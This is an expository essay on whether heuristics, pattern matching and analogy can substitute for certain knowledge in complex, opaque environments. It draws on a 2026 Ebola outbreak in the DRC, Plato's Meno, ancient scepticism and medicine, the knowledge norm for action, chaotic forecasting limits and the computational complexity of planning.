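# Can Pattern Matching and Heuristics Replace Certain Knowledge in a Complex, Opaque World?

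## What guessing, knowing, complexity and opacity mean here

People, animals and machines often have to act without being able to see how their surroundings work. A physician starts treating an infection before a laboratory has identified it, and an investor buys shares without knowing what other investors intend. They rely on rules of thumb, familiar patterns and analogies with past cases. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long disagreed about how far such guessing can replace certain knowledge. Some of the disagreement is about the world, and the rest arises because they use words like "heuristic", "certain" and "complex" to mean different things.

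### A fever in Goma

*Case of Bundibugyo Virus Disease in Goma, Democratic Republic of the Congo* describes a 35-year-old woman who travelled to Goma, in the east of the country, in 2026 with the body of a person who may have died of Ebola disease. Six days after arriving she developed a fever, and clinicians started treating her for malaria. Four days later she had bloody diarrhoea, and they added a drug for possible amoebic dysentery. She got worse and went into hospital. A PCR test there, which copies and detects a virus's genetic material, found Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the virus that causes most Ebola outbreaks. She recovered, and the baby she was breastfeeding showed no sign of infection.

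"Treat a fever in this region as malaria" is a heuristic, a rule that picks an answer or action from part of the available information, with no guarantee of being right. This rule uses only the fever and the place. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as processes that "ignore part of the information", and they hold that only evidence can settle how well such processes work. Heuristics can be deliberate tools. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, describe a decision tree that sorts heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes/no questions. One question is whether the patient is older than 62.5, and how much older makes no difference.

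Pattern matching treats a new case like stored cases it resembles, without deriving the answer from how the thing works. A clinician who has seen a lot of dysentery will think of it first when a patient has fever followed by bloody stools. Analogy carries a solution or prediction from one past case to a new one because they are alike in ways thought to matter. For example, one might expect the vaccine against Zaire ebolavirus, the common species, to work against Bundibugyo virus too. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* warns against assuming equal protection, because the two species differ substantially in the features that the immune system recognises.

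Certain knowledge is true belief held on grounds that rule out error, which is different from feeling sure. Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Certainty*, separates subjective certainty, the highest degree of confidence, from epistemic certainty, which depends on the evidence a person has. A person can have either without the other. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone may hold a belief of the highest possible epistemic standing without realising it, and so feel less confident than the evidence warrants. Klein (1998), in *Certainty*, calls a proposition certain for a person only when there are no legitimate grounds whatsoever to doubt it, and philosophers dispute whether any proposition meets that standard. The woman in Goma tested positive twice, which is excellent evidence, but laboratories sometimes mix up samples, so her diagnosis would still not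 count as certain on a strict reading of Klein.

A belief can be good without being certain. A clinician is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies; for example, about 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of malaria turn out to have it. In 2024 an undiagnosed fever spread through Panzi, also in the DRC. *Deciphering the etiology of the 2024 outbreak of undiagnosed febrile illness* reports malaria parasites in 56 of 108 patients, along with some influenza and COVID-19, and no new pathogen. A clinician who had given each of those patients a 50% chance of carrying the parasite would have been almost perfectly calibrated without knowing which of them carried it.

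### Complexity without opacity, and the reverse

An environment is complex if its outcomes depend on many interacting factors, and opaque if the agent can observe only part of its state or workings. Epidemics are both, which is probably why people treat complexity and opacity as the same thing.

Chess is complex but not opaque. Both players see every piece and know every rule, yet neither can work out every possible continuation. A sealed box with two switches and a lamp is opaque because its owner cannot see the wiring, but it is not complex. The switches have four combined settings, and the lamp is either on or off at each. If the lamp depends only on the current setting, the wiring must produce one of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 on/off patterns.

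Four trials are enough to find out which of the sixteen wirings the box has. A guarantee is a proof that a method or plan succeeds, given stated assumptions about the environment. For example, trying every setting is guaranteed to light the lamp if the wiring stays fixed and some setting lights it, as is the case for fifteen of the sixteen wirings. If somebody rewires the box between trials, the proof is still valid, but the lamp may stay dark.

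Complexity and opacity together soon make guessing necessary. A box with ten switches has 1,024 settings and 2 to the power 1,024 possible wirings, a number with 309 digits. An owner with time for fifty trials has to guess how the other 974 settings behave, probably on the hunch that similar settings behave alike.

### Small worlds, risk and uncertainty

The statistician Leonard Savage gave decision theory one of its standard accounts of rational choice. The agent lists every state *s* the world might be in, gives each a probability p(*s*), and assigns a value u(*a*, *s*) to the result of each act *a* in each state. The best act has the largest total of p(*s*) × u(*a*, *s*) over all the states. Savage thought this method sound only in what he called small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the idea with his two proverbs. A world is small if you can always look before you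 leap, and large if you cannot cross some bridges until you come to them. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son quotes him as admitting that it is beyond human power "to plan a picnic or to play a game of chess" by this method.

Chess and the picnic are different kinds of example. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) counts a world as small when the agent fully knows the structure of the situation. Chess comes close, since the rules fix every position that can arise, but there are too many for a player to work through. A picnic is further from a small world because nobody can list everything that might spoil it. It is clearer to count the work of going through chess positions as complexity, and to reserve "small world" for a problem whose possible states, outcomes and probabilities are all listed in advance. A large world is a problem without such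 a list.

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, made a different distinction. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. A hospital with good records can measure what share of its feverish patients have malaria, so that is a risk. Bundibugyo virus had caused only two outbreaks before 2026, in Uganda in 2007 and in the DRC in 2012 (Zomahoun, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Outbreak of Ebola Disease Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*). Two events are far too few to measure the chance of a third in a given month, so the hospital faced uncertainty in Knight's sense, even though the virus was in the textbooks. The virus was not in the textbooks before 2007, so a doctor in Uganda that year was in a large world, where the true answer was missing from the list of possible diagnoses.

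### What a substitute has to do

A heuristic might replace certain knowledge in any of three senses. It might do as well across many cases. It might be as dependable in a single case, such as the patient a doctor is treating. Or it might work as well in cases unlike any it has been tried on. People who argue about heuristics tend to shift between these senses.

Suppose two clinics each see 1,000 feverish patients, of whom 995 have malaria and five have Ebola disease. One clinic immediately treats everybody for malaria. The other waits for a laboratory diagnosis that is never wrong, but loses five malaria patients because of the delay. Each clinic succeeds with 995 patients, but the quick clinic fails every Ebola patient. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had Ebola instead, the quick clinic would succeed with only 800, while the slow clinic's result would hardly change. So the malaria rule can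 match knowledge on average while failing in individual cases and in a new setting. These counts also leave out the people whom an undetected Ebola patient goes on to infect, so even the tie somewhat overstates how well the quick clinic does.

Something close to this happened in eastern DRC in 2026. Ebola surveillance there depended on GeneXpert, a machine that automates the search for specific pieces of viral genetic material. Its Ebola test detects only Zaire ebolavirus, the species that caused most recorded outbreaks, so "negative on GeneXpert, therefore no Ebola" was a reasonable rule with a good record. The laboratory in the city of Bunia ran its first samples on 30 April, the head of the national biomedical research institute told reporters in WXXI News' *Ebola testing has improved in DRC, but still isn't nearly enough* (2026). These and later samples tested negative. The World Health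 Organization (WHO, 2026) counted 20 negative samples from one health zone. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reports that the institute's laboratory in Kinshasa then ran broader tests and on 14 May found an ebolavirus other than Zaire in eight of 13 samples.

*Known pathogen, unprepared system* describes the test as "working as designed, but for a different species". By 2 December the outbreak had reached 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The negative tests explain only part of that toll, since armed conflict, displacement and poor contact tracing also helped the virus spread.

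### The argument against substitution

The case for thinking that heuristics cannot replace certain knowledge runs in five steps.

1. A heuristic works in a new case only if that case shares whatever made the heuristic work before.
2. In complex environments such matches are rare.
3. In opaque environments the agent often cannot tell whether it has a match.
4. Certain knowledge does not depend on a match.
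5. So some tasks are beyond heuristics.

"Works" in step 1 has to mean "works dependably", because a coin toss can also give the right diagnosis by luck. That makes the claim close to a truism, but it still matters because the shared feature may be one that nobody at the bedside can see. Patients with Zaire and Bundibugyo infections look much alike, but the GeneXpert rule depended on a stretch of genetic sequence that differs between the two viruses.

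The claim that matches are rare is much easier to doubt. Two cases in a complex environment seldom agree in every factor, but a heuristic needs agreement only in the factors that affect its success. If only two of the ten switches on the box are connected to anything, its 1,024 settings reduce to four kinds of case, and matches are common. Similarly, the Panzi outbreak looked new but had mostly a familiar cause, and the ordinary guess was right for about half the patients. The scarcity of close precedents has to be assessed separately in each field.

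Opacity causes harm by hiding which factors matter. Early Bundibugyo disease brings fever, fatigue, muscle pain and headache, and WHO notes that it is difficult to distinguish from malaria without a laboratory test. A negative GeneXpert result looks the same whether the patient has no ebolavirus or has one the test does not detect. Opacity often prevents people from telling such cases apart, but not always. Four health workers at one hospital had died within four days, which does not look much like ordinary malaria.

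A doctor's certain knowledge that a patient has Bundibugyo virus does not seem to depend on whether the doctor has ever met such a patient, but the grounds for it still come from past cases. On 22 May the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, recommended four tests for the virus, and MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) records that the tests' developers had worked from sequences collected in earlier outbreaks. Guarantees have a similar weakness. They hold wherever their assumptions hold, but checking whether the world meets those assumptions can look much like checking for a match.

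The conclusion is narrower than it sounds. The premises don't rule out a heuristic that does as well as knowledge on average, so the manager of the quick clinic could accept all of them and keep the malaria rule. They count against heuristics where a task requires reliability in each individual case or the ability to handle new cases. The argument also has a gap, because if no method can do a task, failing at it isn't a weakness particular to heuristics.

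### The main reply

Critics of the argument point to that gap. On 31 March 2026 Burundi's health authorities received an alert about an illness in Mpanda district that sickened 35 people and killed five. WHO's *Burundi investigates illness that has caused five deaths* (2026) reports that samples tested negative for Ebola, Marburg, Rift Valley fever, yellow fever and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, and *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* puts the number of pathogens tested for at more than 200. The investigators had neither a pattern that fitted nor certain knowledge. Conditions that leave a heuristic without a match tend to remove the grounds for certainty too, because proof and prediction also have limits in a complex world. Marking a heuristic down against certain knowledge in such conditions therefore means comparing it with something nobody has.

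On this view, the proper rivals to pattern matching are partial models, which capture some of how a thing works, and checks, which test whether a rule still applies. The discovery of Bundibugyo virus in 2007 shows what they can do. *Whole-Genome Sequencing for High-Consequence Emerging RNA Viruses* recounts that sensitive tests for the known Zaire, Sudan and Marburg viruses came back negative. Broader antigen and antibody tests did pick up signs of an ebolavirus infection, and a test aimed at a gene found across the whole virus family recovered enough material to sequence. General knowledge of related viruses was enough for the investigators to find one they had not known to look for. A defender of heuristics could fairly answer that this was still pattern matching, only with broader patterns, and the line between a partial model and a well-chosen pattern is not sharp.

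Some defenders of heuristics go beyond asking for a fair comparison. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a mind that ignores information can handle uncertainty more efficiently and robustly than one that relies on heavier, general-purpose processing. If they are right, a model that uses more information may be the worse choice in the same environments where, according to the argument, heuristics should fail. That would be a strong result about performance over many cases, but a doctor still couldn't tell from it whether the rule holds for her current patient.

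The reply also means that people who use a heuristic don't have to show that it matches certainty, but they must still compare it with the same heuristic plus a check. In the DRC, the broader test was available in Kinshasa, but two weeks passed between the first negative result in Bunia and the positive results in Kinshasa. Nobody needed to know which virus it was to send the samples on sooner.

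## Whether acting well requires knowing

Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether people can act well without knowledge. Plato compared a person who knows the way to a place with a person who only has a correct belief about it.

### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1924), Socrates tells the young nobleman Meno about two guides to Larissa, a city in northern Greece. One knows the road from having travelled it, while the other has never been there but has a correct opinion about which way to go. Both get their party there, so Socrates concludes that right opinion is "just as useful as knowledge". Meno objects that a person with knowledge always succeeds, while a person with right opinion only sometimes does. Socrates answers that somebody whose opinion is always right will always succeed too.

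The argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. A guide succeeds by taking the right road.
2. A guide with a true opinion about the road takes the right road, and so does a guide who knows it.
3. So a guide who knows the road does no better than one with a true opinion.

This argument is hard to fault, but it supports heuristics less than it seems to. The second step assumes the opinion is true, whereas a heuristic produces some true opinions and some false ones. "Take the wider road at every fork" might lead to Larissa and fail on the way to Athens. A traveller hiring a guide cannot tell in advance which opinions are true. So Meno had a point, because he was comparing two kinds of guide and Socrates replied only about a guide who happens never to be wrong.

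Meno then wonders why anybody values knowledge more than true opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works supposedly ran away unless tied down. In the translation that Haslanger gives in *Text Analysis Presentation*, "an account of the reason why" ties an opinion down, so that it becomes knowledge and stays put.

Suppose a stranger on the road insists that Larissa lies the other way. A guide who merely believes he is on the right road may turn back, while one who knows that the road follows the river to the city has a reason to keep going. But stubbornness would have kept the first guide on the road just as well. Now suppose that a flood has washed away a bridge overnight. The guide who knew yesterday that the road was open is now as wrong as the one who merely believed it. She can still follow the river to another crossing, because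 she understands why the road runs where it does. Her partial model of the country helps her here, and she could have it without being certain of any of it.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson makes a related point with a burglar who ransacks a house all night, at growing risk of arrest, because he knows there is a diamond in it. A second burglar has heard that the diamond is under the bed, when it is really in a drawer. His belief that the house contains a diamond is also true, but he will probably give up when he finds nothing under the bed. Williamson concludes that knowledge explains the long search better than true belief does. The contrast depends on the second burglar's belief being based on one false detail. A third burglar with good but inconclusive evidence of a diamond somewhere in the house would search just as long, even if the owner had removed it that morning. Broad support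 for his belief seems to keep him looking, and a well-founded guess can have that support too.

### Acting on persuasive impressions

The Stoics, a school that began in Athens around 300 BCE, held that some impressions represent their object so accurately that they could not be false, and that a wise person accepts only these. Their opponents, the Academic sceptics, denied that such impressions exist, since a false impression might look exactly like a true one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* places these sceptics in Plato's Academy between the 3rd and early 1st centuries BCE.

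The Stoics answered that nobody could live that way. They argued that to eat, a person has to accept that the thing on the table is bread. If no impression is certain, a reasonable person can accept none of them, and so can do nothing. Pineda Pérez sorts the Academy's replies to this charge of inaction into two kinds. The first is that action doesn't require acceptance, so a person might reach for the bread without accepting that it is bread. The second is that people can deliberate and guide their actions rationally without any impressions that are certain.

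Carneades, who led the Academy in the 2nd century BCE, gave the best-known reply of the second kind, proposing that people go by persuasive impressions. The later sceptic Sextus Empiricus illustrates this with a man who sees a coil of rope in a dark room, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. When he turns back, it is not moving, but snakes also lie still when numb with cold, so he prods it with a stick before deciding that it is rope. Carneades thought a persuasive impression was enough in trivial matters. In more important ones, he also required that nothing else the person perceived contradict it. Where happiness was at stake, he wanted the person to have examined the surrounding circumstances one by one.

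The right amount of testing also depends on the time available. In another of Sextus's examples, a man running from enemies comes to a ditch and has the impression that more of them are hiding in it. His life is at stake, but he can't stop to look, so he acts on the impression and runs elsewhere.

Obdrzalek (2006) points out in *Living in Doubt* that it is unclear whether Carneades believed any of this or only said it to answer the Stoics. His answer works either way, because one workable method of acting without certainty refutes the claim that there is none. The translation of his Greek term, *pithanon*, matters more, because some scholars render it as "convincing" or "persuasive" and others as "probable", and a convincing impression need not be a probable one. Carneades' tests mostly compare impressions with one another, so a whole set of them can be wrong together, like the first Ebola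 tests in the DRC.

### Doctors who distrusted hidden causes

Ancient doctors also disagreed about whether they needed to know the cause of a disease to treat it. The James Lind Library's *Aulus Cornelius Celsus and empirical and dogmatic medicine* reproduces a Roman account of the Empiricists, who refused to look for hidden causes. They argued that nature is beyond comprehension, as the endless disagreements among theorists show, and that the theorists cure people anyway. They added that doctors learn by practice, as farmers and ships' pilots do. The Rationalists thought that nobody could treat a disease properly without knowing where it came from.

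Kupreeva's *Galen's Empiricist Background* reconstructs the arguments of a two-day debate on this question that the physician Galen wrote up. An Empiricist doctor compiled what he called theorems, which recorded whether a result followed always, usually, half the time or rarely. When experience had not yet supplied a treatment, he used "transition to the similar". Galen's examples elsewhere include moving a remedy from the arm to the thigh, from one skin disease to another that resembles it, and from quinces to medlars as a treatment for diarrhoea. The likeness only suggested what to try, and the doctor did not count the treatment as a discovery until he had tried it.

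The Rationalists objected that new kinds of disease appear that experience has taught doctors nothing about. They said a doctor must then work out how the disease began, or he will have no way of choosing one remedy over another. In Galen's debate, their spokesman also asks how an Empiricist can tell that two cases are alike, since patients differ in countless ways and even the order of symptoms can matter. For example, lethargy followed by convulsions was not a sign of death, but convulsions followed by lethargy were a bad sign. He also argues that no number of observations can make someone an expert, because one observation doesn't, and one more never turns a non-expert into an expert.

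The puzzle is the weakest of these objections. A similar argument would prove that there are no heaps of sand. The puzzle also treats experience as mere repetition, but as Kupreeva stresses, the Empiricists' theorems included how often the opposite happened. The Empiricists also had a good answer to the demand for causes. They listed six rival theories of digestion whose supporters agreed about which foods are easy to digest, so that agreement could hardly have come from the theories.

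Later medicine has given the Empiricists considerable support. Doctors used to give heart-attack patients drugs that suppress irregular heart rhythms, which in theory should have saved lives. Trials showed that the drugs raised mortality, the James Lind Library recounts, while fruit and vegetables prevented scurvy long before anybody understood why. This evidence doesn't answer the objection from new diseases. A doctor facing one has no trial to consult and must decide which old disease it most resembles, and psychologists have since measured how often people misjudge such resemblances in other settings. But a theory of hidden causes only helps if it is roughly right, and for centuries doctors bled their patients because they believed the theory of the four humours.

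### Acting only on what one knows

Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, revived the demand for knowledge in 2008. Their rule applies when the best option depends on whether some claim is true. In such a choice, they hold, it is appropriate to treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if you know it.

Hawthorne and Stanley's main evidence is the way people criticise each other. When Hannah follows a wrong hunch about where a restaurant is, her friend Sarah tells her she shouldn't have gone down that street, since she didn't know. A parent who lets a child play near a dog without knowing whether it bites seems negligent even if the dog does nothing. They think the best explanation is a rule against acting on what one does not know. People sometimes have good excuses for breaking it, but Hawthorne and Stanley think the need for an excuse shows that the rule exists.

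Hawthorne and Stanley also describe a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. Somebody offers a ticket holder one cent for her ticket. She reasons that she will lose, that a losing ticket is worth nothing, and that a cent is better than nothing, so she ought to sell. Her conclusion is absurd, although her premises are very probably true. They argue that her reasoning fails because she does not know she will lose.

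Savage's expected-utility theory gives the same verdict without using the concept of knowledge. If money is all that matters and there is only one prize, keeping the ticket is worth 1/10,000 × $5,000 = $0.50, and selling it is worth $0.01. The holder should be 99.99% confident of losing, but selling for a cent would make sense only if she were more than 99.9998% confident, because even a 1 in 500,000 chance of $5,000 is worth a cent. If she were offered a dollar instead, she should sell, although she still would not know that she will lose.

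Hawthorne and Stanley can accept that. In their view, expected utility determines what to do, and their rule governs the reasons for doing it. If she sells for a dollar on the grounds that she will lose, she does the right thing for a bad reason. She should rely instead on the claim that she will very probably lose, which she does know. They treat other guesses the same way. If three out of five passers-by say that the restaurant is on the left, a driver who does not know where it is still knows what they said, and may turn left for that reason.

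This makes the rule much less demanding than it first looks. The clinicians in Goma did not know that their patient had malaria, but they surely knew that malaria is a common cause of fever there, and under the rule they could act on that. Following the rule still requires knowledge of the evidence or the odds, and somebody in a hurry may have neither. Hawthorne and Stanley say that a person who is 40% confident of rain and rushes out with an umbrella, with no time to find out the real chance, breaks the rule but has an excuse. That is an odd verdict on a sensible precaution. Schwarz thinks such situations are so common that knowledge cannot be the norm. On his view, people can reasonably do no more than look at the available evidence and choose an option with a fairly high chance of success and fairly small downsides.

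### Too little knowledge, and not enough

In *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, Brown (2008) argues against both halves of the rule. In her first case, a woman checks a railway website and leaves the office at noon to catch the 12.20 express. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, which happens to list the same train. Her belief is true and well supported, but too lucky to count as knowledge, yet it seems proper for her to rely on it. Hawthorne and Stanley would say that she has an excuse. Brown replies that she needs no excuse, because nobody who heard about the prank would tell her that she should have left earlier.

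Mueller (2021), in *The knowledge norm of apt practical reasoning*, gives a simpler case. A man goes to the fridge for milk he bought last night, unaware that a burglar has taken it. His belief that the milk is there is false, but going to the fridge is still reasonable. Gao (2017), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, adds the case of scientists who act on theories they believe to be false, because the theories are close enough to the truth for the purpose. Many heuristics are similar. An age cut-off of 62.5 can help doctors sort heart patients, even though nobody thinks the heart changes at that age.

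Knowledge can also fall short of what a decision needs. A surgeon who examined a patient this morning knows that the left kidney is diseased, but Brown thinks she should still check the notes before she cuts. Liz knows that she was born in England, but she would be foolish to bet her home on it to win £1. Hawthorne and Stanley suggest that high stakes might destroy knowledge, so that Liz stops knowing where she was born when somebody offers her the bet. As they concede, this doesn't help with a low-stakes bet that risks £3 to win a tiny fraction of a penny.

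They also suggest that accepting such a bet might be right but reveal a bad habit, one that would cause trouble when Liz only thinks she knows. Brown replies that if Liz were often wrong about such things, she wouldn't know where she was born, and if she is hardly ever wrong, the habit will rarely hurt her. This reply is strongest for the £3 bet. A habit that very occasionally makes somebody lose her home is easier to call a vice, although Brown notes that people run small risks of disaster whenever they cross a road.

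Brown concludes that the standard for acting varies with the situation and may be lower than knowledge, equal to it or higher. Carneades would have agreed, and so would a follower of expected utility, who would have the surgeon check the notes whenever the expected harm from a mistake outweighs the trouble of looking. She lacks an independent check on her memory rather than certainty. The notes could also be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong in the same way as her memory.

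If the rule is false, people's habit of criticising each other for not knowing needs another explanation. Brown compares it to a cook defending how the stew is shared out. The cook can say that Alison gets the biggest portion because she is training for a marathon, but people can deserve a big portion for other reasons, and somebody who is starving might deserve it more. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken, who also thinks that the required justification varies with the situation, offers a more specific explanation. *The Warrant Account and the Prominence of 'Know'* (2018) summarises it before raising three problems. In normal situations, according to Gerken, acting well frequently takes as much justification as knowledge does, and this amount is very frequently enough, so asking whether somebody knew is a good heuristic for judging what they did. On this account the demand for knowledge is a rule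 of thumb, and it should be least reliable in abnormal situations.

Mueller gives knowledge a smaller role, saying it matters to whether a success is the reasoner's own achievement. If two gusts of wind blow an archer's arrow off course and back again, it hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Similarly, if the burglar takes the milk and a roommate happens to replace it, the man who goes to the fridge has reasoned well and gets his milk, but not because he reasoned well. Knowledge makes no difference to whether he gets his milk today, but telling achievement from luck could help in deciding whom to trust next time, because skill, unlike luck, tends to carry over.

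### Crossing the road

Fridges and lotteries are fairly simple, but traffic is a complex system, and people still cross roads all day without much thought. In *A beginner's guide to crossing the road*, van der Merwe and Broadbent (2024) ask how people manage this, and they describe and reject two existing accounts.

The first approach, which Van der Merwe and Broadbent call analytic, holds that simple laws lie beneath the complexity and that people succeed by following rules that reflect those laws. The model is a flock of starlings, whose swirling patterns arise from a few rules that each bird obeys. On this view, a pedestrian applies a rule such as "cross when and only when the green man shows". Van der Merwe and Broadbent object that nobody has reduced complex systems to such laws without obvious exceptions, and that people could not consult the laws at the kerb even if they existed. They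 also think the approach addresses a different problem, that of acting on a system, as a planner does by adding a lane to a motorway. Such interventions are hard and often backfire. The pedestrian is acting within a system, which is usually much easier, because the aim is only to reach the other side.

The rival account, critical complexity, draws on the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. It holds that no model or calculation can cope with complexity, so every decision is ultimately a leap into the unknown, for which the person deciding is responsible. Van der Merwe and Broadbent accept that this may roughly describe a divorce or a choice of career, where people care greatly about the result and have little evidence. Crossing at a green light also has high stakes, but it involves hardly any doubt, and nobody experiences it as a leap.

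One proposal is that people use rules of thumb that hold other things being equal. A pedestrian sees a truck slowing down, remembers how trucks have behaved before, predicts that this one will stop, and walks. This works because complex systems often have surface regularities that people can learn without understanding what produces them, much as a chef learns how food behaves without studying chemistry.

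The evidence comes from South Africa, which has one of the world's highest rates of road deaths. The cited source gives 5,339 pedestrian deaths in a year, in a population of about 60 million. If each person crosses a road once a day, that is roughly one death for every four million crossings. The estimate is deliberately crude and leaves out injuries, but it would have to be wrong by a huge factor to change the conclusion. A more serious reservation is that people designed the traffic system to be predictable, with signals and lanes, and drivers try not to hit anyone, so success at crossing roads is weak evidence that the same approach would work in an epidemic.

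Van der Merwe and Broadbent raise the question of how people know when a complex system is stable, and a person at the kerb cannot answer it from a good average. They mention the visitor to a country where traffic drives on the opposite side. Someone who grew up in South Africa has crossed roads safely for decades by looking right, left and right again. Abroad, he takes his last look to the right, sees an empty road and steps out in front of a car coming from the left.

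## How much certainty a complex world allows

It is harder to predict the weather a month ahead, or whether a long plan will work, than it is for a visitor who is about to look the wrong way before crossing a road to turn his head and see where the cars are. If certain knowledge of such things is unattainable, failing to provide it is not a fault in a heuristic. How close we can get to certainty depends on how fast errors grow, how much computing a plan takes, and how closely the world resembles the model used to prove the plan safe.

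### Errors that grow

Suppose a forecaster knows the exact laws of a system, but her measurement of its present state is slightly off. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. An initial error δ becomes δ × e^(λt) after a time t, where λ is the growth rate. Her forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest she can tolerate. Setting δ × e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

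T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If she measures ten times more precisely, δ becomes δ/10. Because ln(10Δ/δ) = ln(Δ/δ) + ln 10, her horizon extends by (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ. The next tenfold improvement adds the same amount.

*Marginal stability and chaos in the solar system* reports that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to about 150 metres in 10 million years, and to 150 million kilometres, roughly the distance to the Sun, in 100 million years. The astronomer Jacques Laskar describes this as tenfold growth every 10 million years, which makes λ about 0.23 per million years. An astronomer who starts with an error of 15 metres and can tolerate one of 1.5 million kilometres has a horizon of 80 million years. Measuring to 1.5 metres would extend it to 90 million years, and measuring to 15 centimetres would extend it to 100 million.

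Those horizons were too long. Asteroids disturb one another's orbits and pull slightly on the planets, and in a talk on these effects Laskar (2011) put the limit for predicting the Earth's orbit at about 60 million years. Beyond that, each tenfold gain in precision adds only about 50,000 years, so knowing the Earth's position to 15 millimetres instead of 15 metres moves the horizon from 60 million years to 60.15 million. By the formula, λ is about 46 per million years, 200 times the rate for the planets alone. An astronomer who left out the asteroids would have overestimated how long her forecast would stay reliable.

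Weather has a much shorter horizon. In the AI weather models that *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) examines, errors double in about 33 to 37 hours and grow roughly exponentially for the first five to eight days. If errors double every 35 hours, measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely would extend forecasts by about 4.8 days. The real gain is probably smaller, because errors in small features such as single storms grow faster than errors in large ones. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite an estimate that a tenfold cut in today's initial errors would extend skilful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days.

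Fast error growth at small scales could limit how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the instruments. Suppose an error takes two days to spread from features 100 kilometres across to features 1,000 kilometres across, one day to spread from 10 kilometres to 100, half a day from 1 kilometre to 10, and so on. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four days, however small the features the forecaster can measure. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere has such a limit. Vonich and Hakim cite later work that found his model unsuited to measuring the real limit, and they trace the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 study that extrapolated from an early climate model.

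They also produced forecasts that kept some skill beyond two weeks, though only in hindsight. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until the forecast from GraphCast, an AI weather model, came as close as possible to the weather that had followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and with more precise arithmetic some skill lasted for 33 days. When they gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different weather model, the error fell by 21% at most, so many of the adjustments probably made up for GraphCast's own faults. The atmosphere may well be predictable for longer than two weeks, but forecasters can't use this method because it requires the weather they are trying to predict.

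The forecast horizon limits rules of thumb too. If nobody can calculate whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day six months from now, no pattern in today's clouds will reveal it. The best available guess is the share of similar past days on which it rained, and that guess can be well calibrated. Some questions about the far future remain easy because chaos disrupts the order of events more than their averages. For example, July in Paris will almost certainly be warmer than January. People seldom need a long forecast if they can keep correcting their course, as a sailor does by adjusting the rudder every few seconds before errors can grow.

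All of this assumes that the forecaster knows the laws. If she has to learn them from past weather, she also needs enough data.

### Plans that take too long to find

Certainty can be out of reach even when nothing is hidden or left to chance. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a very simple kind of planning problem, made up of conditions that are each true or false and actions that each require some conditions and change others. For example, block C sits on block A, block B stands next to them, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time. The planner should put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

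With *n* conditions there are 2 to the power *n* possible states. A shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than 2 to the power *n* steps, but it can come close. If the conditions work like the digits of a binary counter, and the goal is to get from all zeros to all ones, the plan has to pass through every number in between. With 100 digits that takes about 10 to the power 30 steps, or about 40 trillion years for a machine that takes a billion steps a second.

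Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Planning belongs to this class because a program can look for a state halfway between the start and the goal, then for states halfway along each half, and so on. It needs to remember only about one state for each round of halving, although it may have to try an enormous number of states.

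"Complete" means that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. To prove this, Bylander took an arbitrary program with limited memory and wrote actions that imitate its steps one by one, so that a plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. A planner that was always fast could therefore be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. Bylander assumes, as is customary, that no such planner exists. Simple actions don't help much, since the result holds even if every action has two preconditions and two effects. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) note in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* that the problem is still hard with one of each, but researchers don't yet know exactly how hard.

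Opacity makes planning harder still. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. The agent knows the probability that each action will change the world from one state to another, but it sees only noisy signs of the current state. If it has a fixed number of steps, the problem is again PSPACE-complete, as Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) recount in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*.

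Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that probabilistic planning is undecidable when there is no limit on the number of steps. There is always a right answer to whether some way of acting earns more than a given amount, but no algorithm can find it in every case, even with unlimited time. So no algorithm can make an agent always act optimally in every such world.

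An agent that settles for nearly optimal results may escape this. Madani and colleagues' result rules out approximate answers only where the agent weights distant rewards as much as near ones. Suppose instead that the agent can earn at most one point per step and that each step counts 10% less than the one before. Then everything it could earn after the hundredth step is worth at most 0.9¹⁰⁰ / 0.1, or about 0.0003 points, so it can ignore those later rewards and plan for a hundred steps.

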